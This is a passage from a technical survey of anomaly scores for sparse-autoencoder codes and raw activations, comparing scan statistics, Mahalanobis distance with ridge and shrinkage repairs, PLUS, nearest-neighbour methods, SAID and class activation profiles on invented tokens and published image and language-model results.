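| B (one new pair) | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (one strong activation) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| D (five rare latents, independent) | 26.6 | 26.6 | 0 | 46.0 |
| D (five rare latents, always together) | About −10 | About −10 | 0 | 46.0 |

Only the Ising model can flag B, and only the scan can flag C. If D's rare latents are a single event, the Ising model and the tree both account for this and score D as less unusual than the ordinary token. The scan counts each p-value as separate evidence, so it gives D the same score whether or not the latents are a single event.

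The scan fails on every token if it allows p-values up to 0.5, the limit that Akinwande and colleagues used. The ordinary token has 50 latents with p-values of 0.02, which together score 195.6. Replacing a few with rarer ones doesn't help, because the largest p-value in the group determines the score. A limit of 0.001 excludes the common latents in this example, but real activations vary in strength. The p-value of a latent with a firing rate of 0.02 falls below the limit whenever its activation is among its strongest 5%. A normal token with 50 such latents would have 2.5 below the limit on average, and any two score at least 13.8, as much as token A or C. Scanning therefore seems better suited to groups like the one in D than to a single odd latent.

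### Scanning experiments on raw activations

Akinwande and colleagues used the single-input scan to detect adversarial audio, which contains small changes designed to make a speech recogniser produce the wrong text. They scored each recording using p-values based on 800 clean recordings for the recogniser DeepSpeech. In one test, four layers gave AUROCs of 0.568, 0.038, 0.982 and 0.527. The third layer separated adversarial from clean recordings very well, but in the second, nearly all adversarial recordings scored lower than clean ones. Without labelled attacks, a user would have had no obvious way to pick the right layer.

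In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) scanned two language models, BERT and OPT 6.7B. Their clean data were true statements about cities. Each test set had 800 statements, 10% of them false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." They broke ties at random and used Higher Criticism, a statistic that divides the excess of small p-values by its standard deviation. The scan searched for a group of statements and a group of neurons at the same time. This is easier than judging each statement as it arrives, because the scan can use patterns shared by many false statements.

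They repeated the test on ten samples and compared the scan with a classifier trained on 1,739 false statements about other topics. The table gives average results for the version that combined separate scans for unusually high and unusually low activations. Precision is the share of flagged statements that were false, and recall is the share of false statements that the method flagged.

| Model and layer | Scan precision | Scan recall | Classifier precision | Classifier recall |
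|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.091 | 0.610 | 0.099 | 0.730 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.065 | 0.465 | 0.128 | 0.428 |
| OPT, layer 20 | 0.450 | 0.605 | 0.330 | 0.742 |
| OPT, layer 24 | 0.693 | 0.418 | 0.274 | 0.752 |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 0.10, so the scan found nothing useful in BERT. On OPT, the scan was more precise than the classifier but missed more false statements. Its precision at layer 24 varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

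These experiments used the models' own neurons, not SAE latents. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a scan of SAE latents, or a test of Ising energies or Chow-Liu trees as anomaly scores for SAE codes.

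## Gaussian distance on sparse codes

Most of the scores so far use only which latents are active, but a Gaussian model also uses how strongly they fire. Its anomaly score, the Mahalanobis distance, is a standard choice for dense features, where every entry of the vector changes from one input to the next. The covariance of sparse codes is harder to estimate, and the rarest latents can dominate the distance.

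### The full distance and why it breaks down

Write μ for the average clean code and Σ for the covariance matrix. The diagonal of Σ contains each latent's variance, and the other entries record how each pair of latents varies together. The squared distance of a code f is:

d²(f) = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation in units of the clean data's spread and corrects for correlations. If five latents always fire together, the full distance counts them as one event. Half of d² equals the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian, apart from a constant, so d² can be compared with surprisal.

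This distance requires inverting the covariance matrix Σ, which is not always possible. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, point out that a covariance matrix computed from n samples has rank at most n − 1. With 16,384 latents and one averaged code for each of 2,000 clean documents, at least 14,385 directions have no variance, so Σ has no inverse.

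They tested how much a poor covariance estimate matters on a chatbot task, recognising types of request the system was not built for. The features were 768-entry vectors from the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned on five examples per request type. The AUROC was 0.850 with a covariance computed from 60 sentences and 0.989 with the same model and a covariance computed from about 30,000, so the lower score was due to the covariance estimate rather than the features. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 sentences.

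More data can't fully solve the problem for SAE codes. A latent that never fired has zero variance, and the invented SAE still has 4,000 such latents after a million tokens. On/off codes from a TopK SAE also have zero variance in the direction that sums all the latents, because exactly 50 are active on every token.

A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variance. Johnston and colleagues similarly projected the data onto the directions that vary in the trusted set for one of their offline scores. On sparse codes, this discards the clearest evidence of an anomaly. The never-seen latent in token A would add nothing to the score, and the token would look slightly more normal than the ordinary token because it has one fewer active latent.

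A Gaussian also has the wrong shape for a sparse latent. An on/off latent with a firing rate of 0.02 has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so it is seven standard deviations above its mean whenever it fires. A Gaussian variable gets that high about once in 800 billion draws, whereas this latent does so on one token in 50.

The full covariance doesn't help much with token B either. Its two common latents never fire together in the clean data, but their correlation is only about −0.02. If they are uncorrelated with all other latents, the pair adds 100 to d², compared with 98 if they were independent. The ordinary token scores about 2,500, so a difference of 2 would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

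### Why the diagonal version favours the rarest latents

The simplest way to avoid estimating 134 million covariances is to ignore them. Diagonal Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a variance for each latent:

d²(f) = Σ (f_j − μ_j)² / σ_j²

For a latent that is either 0 or 1 and fires at rate p, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). When it fires, it adds:

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p

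This is close to 1/p for a rare latent. When it stays silent, it adds only p/(1 − p), which is close to p. Surprisal grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the Mahalanobis term grows with 1/p itself:

| Firing rate | Surprisal when it fires | Diagonal Mahalanobis term when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 49 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 9,999 |
| 0.0000005 | 14.5 | 1,999,999 |

The last row gives the smoothed rate for a latent that never fired in a million tokens. Such a latent counts for less than four common latents under surprisal, but about 40,000 under diagonal Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis score is nearly proportional to the sum of 1/c_j that Zhou and colleagues used to choose training examples, though they chose that weight deliberately and here it follows from a Gaussian assumption.

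Real activations vary in strength, which changes the size of the terms but not the pattern. If the standard deviation of a latent's nonzero activations equals their mean, a firing of average strength adds about 1/(2p) instead of 1/p.

The example tokens gain the following amounts over the ordinary token, again assuming that every clean activation was 1:

| Token | Summed surprisal | Diagonal Mahalanobis |
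|---|---|---|
| A (one never-seen latent) | 10.6 | About 2,000,000 |
| B (one new pair) | 0 | 0 |
| C (one strong activation) | 0 | 1,216 |
| D (five rare latents) | 26.5 | 49,750 |

Token A's score is now 40 times token D's, whereas summed surprisal ranked D above A. The gap depends heavily on smoothing. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 halves A's score but lowers the surprisal of the never-seen latent by only 0.7 nats.

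Token C scores above the ordinary token because the distance squares the activation. An activation of 5 on a latent with a rate of 0.02 adds about as much as an activation of 1 on a latent 25 times rarer. Token B still gains nothing, because the diagonal version has no terms for pairs of latents.

Because never-seen latents have such small variances, the score mostly ranks tokens by how many of these latents they contain. This may be why Johnston and colleagues found that the diagonal version, which they call "independent Mahalanobis", did about as well as the novelty count on average.

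### The clean scores have the same problem

Rare latents also dominate the variation in normal scores. An on/off latent contributes exactly 1 to the average clean score, whatever its firing rate, because a rarer latent fires less often but adds proportionately more when it does. The variance of its contribution is:

1/(p(1 − p)) − 4

This is again close to 1/p. If latents are independent, their variances add. The 2,500 latents with a rate of 0.02 in an earlier example would give the score a standard deviation of about 340, and 1,000 latents with a rate of 0.0001 would give it about 3,200. By the Good-Turing estimate, one normal token in 2,500 contains a never-seen latent, which adds about 2 million to the score. These tokens alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 40,000.

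A threshold set two standard deviations above the clean average would therefore miss token D. A percentile of the scores on held-out clean tokens is a safer threshold. Even then, many normal tokens score about as high as D, because a single latent that fired 20 times in the clean data adds 50,000 to a token's score, as much as D's five rare latents combined.

### Variance floors and shrinkage

One repair stops variances from getting too small, usually by adding a constant ε (called a ridge) to each of them. A unit activation can then add at most 1/ε. Another, shrinkage, mixes the covariance matrix with a simpler one:

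Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α · v · I

Here v is the average variance across latents and I is the identity matrix. The mixing weight α is unrelated to the smoothing constant. In the invented SAE, v is about 0.003, so α = 0.1 works much like a ridge of 0.0003.

The table shows how each repair changes the gains over the ordinary token when the score ignores correlations:

| Repair | Token A | Token C | Token D |
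|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 2,000,000 | 1,216 | 49,750 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 3,286 | 1,329 | 12,583 |
| Ridge of 0.001 | 953 | 1,157 | 4,311 |
| Ridge of 0.1 | 2 | 199 | 10 |

With any ridge above about 0.000025, D again scores higher than A. A ridge of 0.1 is larger than every latent's variance, so rarity hardly matters and the score approaches straight-line distance. Token C then scores highest, because its activation is far from the usual value. The ridge therefore partly determines which kind of anomaly gets the highest score. A sensible value also depends on the scale of the activations, so it can't be copied from one SAE to another.

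Talur and colleagues compared these repairs on dense features. With five examples per request type, the unrepaired distance had AUROCs from 0.714 to 0.943 on four data sets. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 raised the range to 0.902–0.949, and the diagonal version did almost as well, at 0.905–0.948. The advantage over the unrepaired distance disappeared on one data set with 1,500 examples for the 768 features. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that a diagonal model detected anomalies close to the normal data better than a model with a single covariance shared by all classes.

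These results are encouraging for diagonal distance in general, but dense features rarely have variances near zero. The tests don't include anything like a latent that fires once in a million tokens.

Ledoit and Wolf's method sets the shrinkage weight automatically by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies it to dense features from an object detector. In sparse codes, though, common latents account for most of the squared error. With a million tokens and independent latents, the formula would give a weight of only about 0.003 in the invented SAE. That is too small to limit the influence of the rarest latents, so A would again outrank D.

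### A test on real SAE codes

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* directly tests the ridge. It trains detectors on about 206,000 safe responses from each of six language models, then tests whether they recognise harmful content and successful attacks. Each response has one code, taken at the last token from an SAE with 16,384 latents. The paper groups the safe codes into 50 or 100 clusters, keeps the 100 to 400 latents that fire most often overall, and fits a separate covariance matrix to each cluster.

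With a ridge of 0.001, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81, depending on the model. The largest ridge tested, 0.1, gave the best AUROC on five of the six models. Even with its best ridge, Mahalanobis distance did worse than straight-line distance to the cluster's centre on every model except Gemma 4 26B, where it scored 0.785 against 0.727. The largest gap was on Qwen3 8B, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.770 and straight-line distance scored 0.917.

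The experiment had already removed the rarest latents, so extreme values of 1/p can't be the whole explanation. The paper attributes the result to poorly estimated covariances, since each cluster had only tens of examples per latent. Another possible explanation is that some latents are common overall but rare within a particular cluster, which would bring back part of the original problem. The preference for a large ridge fits either explanation, because in both cases dividing by the estimated spread did more harm than good.

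### Dropping rare latents or keeping principal components

A more drastic repair is to discard every latent below a minimum count. This removes the smallest variances and shrinks the covariance matrix. With 400 latents, the matrix has about 80,000 distinct entries instead of 134 million. But the detector then ignores never-seen latents, so it would need a separate novelty count to catch token A.

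The same paper tested this step with a simpler score, the sum of absolute differences from the cluster's centre. Keeping only the most frequent latents raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B. It changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Rare latents seem to have contributed more noise than information in these tests.

But the best number of latents to keep varied widely. With 100 clusters, GPT-oss did best with 50 latents (0.875) and fell to 0.748 with 200 or more. Qwen3 scored 0.378 with 50 latents, worse than chance, and 0.915 with 200. The main experiments chose the number using labelled anomalies, which someone with only clean data would not have.

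The detector can also reduce the number of dimensions by keeping only the leading principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the clean data varies most. *ReMaD* (2026) builds a reduced inverse covariance this way for dense features. It keeps the main directions of variation around class centres and drops the others, because dividing by their small variances would magnify noise.

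Surprisingly few components may explain most of the variance in SAE codes. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, 72 components explained 90% of the variance in codes for Llama 3 8B, and 43 were enough for Qwen3 8B. However, variance mostly reflects latents that fire often or strongly. In the invented SAE, a latent with a rate of 0.0001 supplies about 0.0002% of the total variance, and a never-seen latent supplies none. If the rare latents are independent of the common ones, the leading components would leave out both A's new latent and D's five rare ones, so the part of the code outside those components would need its own score.

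### PLUS: a Gaussian in directions chosen by an SAE

The most developed fix uses the SAE to choose a small set of directions, then fits a Gaussian to the dense features along them. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) call this method PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal) and test it on image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

PLUS starts from the vector in the classifier's last hidden layer, scaled to length 1. A TopK SAE with 6,144 latents, 32 of them active per image, learns to reconstruct these vectors. The rest of the method works as follows:

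1. For each class, find the 16 latents with the highest average activation, using at most 300 training images.
2. Take their decoder directions and convert them into 16 perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace. This step is called orthonormalisation.
3. Project the dense vectors of the class's training images onto these directions, and compute their mean and 16 × 16 covariance matrix, with a ridge of 0.001.
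4. For a new image, use the classifier's predicted class c and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance in that class's subspace.

Write Q_c for the matrix of perpendicular directions, b for the SAE's decoder offset, and μ_c and Σ_c for the class's mean and covariance. The score for a dense vector x is then:

u = Q_cᵀ(x − b)

z(x) = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c)

Per-class whitening multiplies by the inverse of each class's own covariance, so a displacement counts for more in a direction where that class varies little. The covariance has only 136 distinct entries, so 300 images are enough to estimate it reasonably well.

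PLUS therefore uses the codes only to choose directions. It measures the dense vector, and no part of z depends on which latents fire on the new image. Shin and Kim chose this design because the set of active latents changes too much between images of the same class to provide fixed coordinates. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, scores the codes themselves.

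This design avoids the 1/p problem, but it cannot detect a latent's rarity directly. If an unfamiliar latent fires, it affects z only to the extent that its direction overlaps with the 16 chosen ones.

### How much PLUS adds

Shin and Kim don't propose PLUS as a detector on its own. They add z to the score of an existing detector, after standardising both using correctly classified validation images:

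combined score = standardised detector score + 0.5 × standardised z

They set the weight to 0.5 without tuning it, and tested the combination with 18 detectors on seven classifiers. Near-distribution anomalies are images that resemble the ImageNet classes but belong to none of them. Far-distribution anomalies resemble those classes less, and include plants, textures and assorted web photographs.

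PLUS raised the average near-distribution AUROC in all 126 combinations of detector and classifier. The table gives results for three detectors on two of the classifiers. "Energy" is computed from the classifier's raw outputs, "nearest neighbour" is the distance to stored training examples, and MDS++ is a Mahalanobis distance on dense vectors scaled to length 1.

| Classifier and detector | Near, alone | Near, with PLUS | Far, alone | Far, with PLUS |
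|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, energy | 0.624 | 0.733 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B/16, nearest neighbour | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| ViT-B/16, MDS++ | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| ResNet-50, energy | 0.759 | 0.807 | 0.895 | 0.930 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 0.686 | 0.753 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| ResNet-50, MDS++ | 0.747 | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.955 |

Weak detectors gained more than strong ones. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC of a gradient-based detector rose from 0.393, which is worse than chance, to 0.594. Near-distribution anomalies remained difficult to detect, with no AUROC in the table exceeding 0.811.

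Combining two detectors often improves detection regardless of what they measure, so Shin and Kim also added z to 714 combinations of two existing detectors. Near-distribution AUROC rose in every case, by an average of 0.017 to 0.051 depending on the classifier. This is strong evidence that z contains information the other scores lack.

Results on far-distribution anomalies were more mixed. AUROC rose in 321 of 378 comparisons across three data sets, and no drop exceeded about 0.018. Results were weakest on textures, where half of the detectors got worse with the classifiers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Shin and Kim explain that close-up textures contain no objects and deviate little within the predicted class's subspace, so z weakens a detector that already recognises them.

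The weight controls this trade-off. Far-distribution AUROC usually peaked at a weight of about 0.25 and then declined. Near-distribution AUROC levelled off at a weight of about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, but kept rising on ResNet-50. The best weight therefore depends on which anomalies matter more, which can't be determined from clean data alone.

### Does the SAE matter?

To find out where the gain comes from, Shin and Kim replaced the 16 chosen directions with alternatives and kept everything else the same. The table gives near-distribution AUROCs for MDS++ combined with z, which they re-estimated for this comparison.

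| Directions used for z | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Average of seven classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MDS++ alone) | 0.799 | 0.747 | 0.789 | 0.778 |
| 16 most active latents | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.809 | 0.797 |
| 16 random latents | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.780 | 0.777 |
| 16 random directions | 0.796 | 0.745 | 0.785 | 0.777 |
| 16 principal components of the class | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.797 |

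Random latents and random directions gave essentially no benefit, so reducing the number of dimensions helps only when the directions suit the class. Principal components computed separately for each class did as well on average as the SAE's directions and were the best choice on five of the seven classifiers, so suitable directions don't have to come from an SAE.

The argument for the SAE is that its directions perform consistently across classifiers. They were never more than 0.009 below the best alternative, while the class's principal components were as much as 0.019 below. Shin and Kim don't claim that the SAE gives the best possible subspace.

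Each class also needs its own covariance. When all classes shared one, z added almost nothing on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.748. Shin and Kim also replaced z with a per-class Mahalanobis distance on the full dense vector, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to estimate the covariance. The AUROC was then 0.805 on ViT-B/16, 0.756 on ResNet-50 and 0.791 on Swin-T, lower than PLUS on all three. For these classifiers, fitting a Gaussian in a few well-chosen directions worked better than fitting one in every direction with shrinkage.

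## Nearest-neighbour and class-profile distances on sparse codes

A Gaussian model reduces the clean data to a mean and a covariance. Nearest-neighbour methods keep the clean codes and measure how far a new code is from the closest of them. Class-profile methods keep one average code per class and compare each input with the average for its own class. Neither method has to divide by a latent's variance, so a single latent that was never active on the clean data can't dominate the score. But both rely on similar inputs having similar codes, and sparse codes often differ a lot even between similar inputs.

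### Distance to the k-th neighbour and local outlier factor

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes the usual method for dense vectors. The detector scales every clean vector to length 1 and stores it. It scales a new vector the same way, and the score is the Euclidean distance from that vector to its k-th nearest stored vector.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, set the threshold by computing the same distance for each clean vector and choosing the value that 99% of these distances fall below. They tried k = 1, 10 and 100 on radar images, and the choice of k made little difference.

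On text, this threshold can be too low. The nearest neighbour of a clean token is often another token from the same document, but a token in a new document has no such neighbour, so too many normal tokens would exceed the threshold. Comparing each clean token only with tokens from other documents avoids this. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do something similar when they calibrate a threshold on satellite data. Because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, they compare training pixels only with pixels from other blocks of the map.

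A single threshold also treats all regions of the data alike. Suppose the clean data contains form letters, whose codes are nearly identical, and essays, whose codes vary widely. A slightly altered form letter may be far from the other form letters by their standards, yet closer to them than any essay is to its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), address this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Their local outlier factor (LOF) takes three steps:

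reach(p, o) = the larger of the distance from p to o and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of p)

LOF(p) = average of density(o) / density(p) over the same neighbours

The first step stops very small distances from making the density erratic. If the altered letter has an average reach of 0.5 and its neighbours each have one of 0.1, its LOF is 5. An essay with an average reach of 1, the same as its neighbours, has an LOF of 1, which is normal.

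LOF assigns infinite density to a point with k exact duplicates. In most language models, the start-of-sequence marker has the same code in every document, so duplicates are certain unless the user removes it. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only distinct points. LOF also carries little information when all distances are nearly equal, which can happen with sparse codes. Breunig and colleagues prove that if the reachability distances in a group of points differ by at most 5%, any point deep inside the group has a LOF between about 0.95 and 1.05.

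### What Euclidean, cosine and Jaccard distance measure

Take two codes that each have 50 active latents, all with an activation of 1, and share m of them. Then:

Euclidean distance = √(100 − 2m)

cosine similarity = m / 50

Jaccard similarity = m / (100 − m)

All three depend only on m, so they rank neighbours identically. They differ once activations vary in strength or codes vary in their number of active latents. Jaccard similarity ignores strength. Cosine similarity ignores a code's overall scale but depends on the relative strengths of its latents. Euclidean distance depends on both. Scaling codes to length 1 first, as in the standard nearest-neighbour method, makes Euclidean distance rank neighbours as cosine similarity does.

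The next table compares the invented tokens with two clean codes. The first is an exact copy of the ordinary token, and the second shares only 10 of the ordinary token's 50 latents. The values in the second code's column are averaged over the possible choices of which latents change.

| Token | Euclidean distance to the copy | Jaccard similarity to the copy | Cosine similarity to the copy | Cosine similarity to the distant code |
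|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A (one never-seen latent) | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| B (one new pair) | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| C (one strong activation) | 4.0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| D (five rare latents) | 3.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

A and B always tie because each differs from the copy by one latent and the distance doesn't depend on how rare that latent is. Weighting latents by rarity, as in the similarity searches described earlier, would separate A and B.

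Even a change of one latent is visible when there is a near-identical clean code to compare against. Such a match may be realistic for traffic that follows fixed templates. The differences practically disappear when only the distant code is available. If normal tokens share 8 to 12 latents with their nearest clean codes, their cosine similarities range from 0.16 to 0.24, and all four test tokens fall within that range.

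### Why most codes are about equally far apart

Two random sets of 50 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 share 50 × 50 / 16,384 = 0.15 latents on average. About 86% of such pairs share none, which puts them at a Euclidean distance of exactly 10. Among a million random clean codes, the nearest to a new one would typically share four latents with it, at a distance of 9.6, only 4% closer than the farthest.

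This is an example of distance concentration. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition in which a nearest-neighbour search is unstable if the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1 as the number of dimensions grows. A small change to the input can then give it entirely different nearest neighbours. Adding clean data helps only slowly, as *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) found for high-dimensional data in general. In the random example, a hundred times as many clean codes would raise the best overlap from four latents to five or six.

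Lakshman and colleagues prove that search on sparse vectors is stable under two main conditions: a few entries must account for most of each vector's total, and these important entries must overlap between vectors. The first condition is not enough without the second. Sparsity alone therefore does not guarantee stable search on SAE codes, and it also matters how many latents related inputs share.

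Some overlap between codes is also uninformative. If the invented SAE had 100 dense latents that each fired on 20% of tokens, two unrelated tokens would share four of them on average, which is as many latents as a token would share with its best match among a million random codes. The nearest neighbour might then be a token at a similar position in its document rather than one on a similar subject.

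Concentration also tends to produce hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that when all distances are similar, a point slightly closer than most to the data mean becomes the nearest neighbour of many points without being meaningfully close to any of them. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), earlier research traced hubs to the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary rather than to sparsity.

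SAEs with a varying number of active latents can create hubs in a simpler way. Under Euclidean distance, a clean code with only 10 active latents is 7.7 away from a code with 50, even if the two have no latents in common. A clean code with 50 active latents is closer only if it shares more than 20 of them with that code. The clean codes with the fewest active latents therefore become the nearest neighbours of nearly every unusual token and make it look less unusual. Cosine and Jaccard similarity avoid this, because two codes with no latents in common score zero however many latents are active in each. One can check for hubs of either kind by counting how often each clean code appears among the neighbours of the others. The package *scikit-hubness* (2019) does this and includes methods for reducing hubness.

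### Unstable codes, stable averages

Shin and Kim measured the overlap for real images while developing PLUS, their detector that uses an SAE only to choose directions. On the classifier ViT-B/16, the active sets of two images of the same class had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09. Their SAE has 32 active latents out of 6,144, so two such images share about five active latents, far more than the 0.17 expected by chance, but the other 27 or so still differ.

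In an earlier paper from the same group, Oh and colleagues describe the codes of normal images as "consistent, class-specific activation patterns". This finding is about averages, so it need not conflict with the later one. They average the codes of each class's training images and call the result a class activation profile. The profiles of different classes barely overlap unless the classes are related. The cosine similarity is 0.94 between the profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies, and 0.03 between those of Shih Tzus and passenger cars.

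A class's average code can be stable even when the codes of its individual images overlap little. Suppose a class draws on 192 latents, each active on one image in six. Each image then has about 32 active latents, and two images share about 5.3 of them, which matches the Jaccard similarity of 0.09. But if we split 300 images into two halves and average the codes in each half, the two averages have a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

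Averaging also helps with scoring. In this example, two images of the class have a cosine similarity of 0.17, and even the nearest of 300 images would share only about 11 latents with a new one, giving a similarity of 0.34. A single image has a similarity of 0.41 to the class average, while a random code would have about 0.01. Oh and colleagues' SAE seems similar, since each class used about 18.8% of the 7,680 latents, or about 1,440, while each image activated 128.

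### SAID: cosine similarity to the class average

Karmacharya and colleagues published Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection (SAID) in July 2026. It trains a separate TopK SAE at each of several layers of an image classifier, then averages the codes of each class's training images at every layer. For a new image, it takes the class c that the classifier predicts and computes:

S(x) = average over layers l of cos(z_l, μ_c,l)

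Here z_l is the image's code at layer l, and μ_c,l is the average code of class c at that layer. A low score flags the image as anomalous. These codes are less sparse than those of most language-model SAEs. On ViT-B/16, 128 or 384 of the SAEs' 2,048 latents are active.

The table gives averages over eight sets of images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the dense vector outside the main directions of variation.

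| Method | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.874 | 37.1% | 0.872 | 34.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 | 35.2% | 0.740 | 57.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.890 | 35.8% | 0.856 | 40.3% |
| ViM | 0.893 | 36.0% | 0.893 | 29.3% |
| SAID | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.896 | 30.5% |

SAID clearly leads on ViT-B/16 but is about level with ViM on ResNet-50. Most of the lead comes from close-up textures and from images that look very different from ordinary photographs, such as handwritten digits. On the two sets that most resemble the normal classes, SAID had AUROCs of 0.726 and 0.873 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.726 and 0.872 for relative Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-50, SAID scored 0.643 on the harder of these two sets, while using the classifier's largest output scored 0.725.

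Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding earlier layers to the final one raised SAID's AUROC on every test set. Earlier layers were best for detecting textures and digitally corrupted photographs, while the final layer was best for unfamiliar objects that resemble the normal classes. Weighting the layers unequally did not consistently improve on a plain average.

Extra layers also helped the nearest-neighbour method, whether it used SAE codes or raw activations, and they helped it more than they helped SAID. They made relative Mahalanobis distance perform worse in some cases. The nearest-neighbour method in the table uses only one layer, so part of SAID's lead comes from its extra layers rather than its SAEs.

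SAID also improved as Karmacharya and colleagues let more latents fire, up to about 448. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, that is more than a fifth of the dictionary, so the method doesn't seem to need very sparse codes. Its practical advantage is that it stores one average per class and layer instead of a large set of reference vectors.

### Class activation profiles: comparing shares of activation

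Oh and colleagues (April 2026) use one SAE, trained on the vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise the whole image. They noticed that unfamiliar images do activate the main latents of their predicted class, but more weakly and evenly than normal images do. Their score measures this change in shape:

1. For each class, find the core latents, which are the 15% with the highest average activation (1,152 of 7,680).
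2. Divide each core latent's average activation by the total over all core latents. This gives the class's shares, Q.
3. Do the same with the new image's activations on the core latents of its predicted class. This gives the image's shares, P.
4. Compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

If a class has three core latents with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an image with the same shares scores 0. An image with shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 scores 0.63.

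Real images can't score 0, because at most 128 of the 1,152 core latents are active. If the active latents hold a share w of the class's profile, the lowest possible score is −ln w, which is about 0.9 for w = 0.4 and 2.3 for w = 0.1. The score therefore depends heavily on how much of the class's usual activation the image's active latents cover, as well as on their relative strengths.

Latents outside the core don't enter the formula. A never-seen latent would affect the score only by displacing a core latent from the active set, so this method can't replace a novelty count.

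On ViT-B/16, the method had an average FPR95 of 41.0% over five test sets, the lowest among the standard methods that Oh and colleagues compared. Its AUROC of 0.873 was just behind relative Mahalanobis distance at 0.876. On the Swin-T classifier, it again narrowly had the lowest FPR95 (43.6%), but several methods had a higher AUROC. When the normal data was CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the method did slightly worse than nearest-neighbour distance on dense vectors (AUROC 0.872 against 0.876, FPR95 45.4% against 45.0%), and ViM did better than both.

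Performance barely changed when the share of core latents varied between 12% and 20%, and AUROC was also fairly insensitive to the SAE's width and k. The choice of distance mattered much more:

| Distance to the class profile | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on shares | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Euclidean | 0.853 | 44.8% |
| Cosine | 0.814 | 57.5% |

Cosine came last here, whereas Karmacharya and colleagues found it the best of the distances they tried. Sparsity may be the reason. Only 1.7% of latents are active in Oh and colleagues' SAE, compared with 6% or 19% in SAID's on the same classifier, and the cosine similarity between a code and an average is noisier when few latents are active. But the layers and SAE training also differ, so we can't tell from these two papers whether sparsity is the cause.

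### Sparse codes, extra layers or class labels?

Both papers test ViT-B/16 on the same five sets of unfamiliar images, so their average results over those sets can be compared. SHE, an older method, compares the dense last-layer vector with a stored pattern for the predicted class. MDS++, the Mahalanobis method from the PLUS tests, also uses class averages.

| Method | Vectors | Uses class labels | Layers | AUROC | FPR95 |
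|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Dense | No | One | 0.841 | 47.4% |
| SHE | Dense | Yes | One | 0.859 | 44.6% |
| Mahalanobis | Dense | Yes | One | 0.872 | 44.4% |
| MDS++ | Dense | Yes | One | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| Class activation profiles | SAE codes | Yes | One | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| SAID | SAE codes | Yes | Several | 0.889 | 38.8% |

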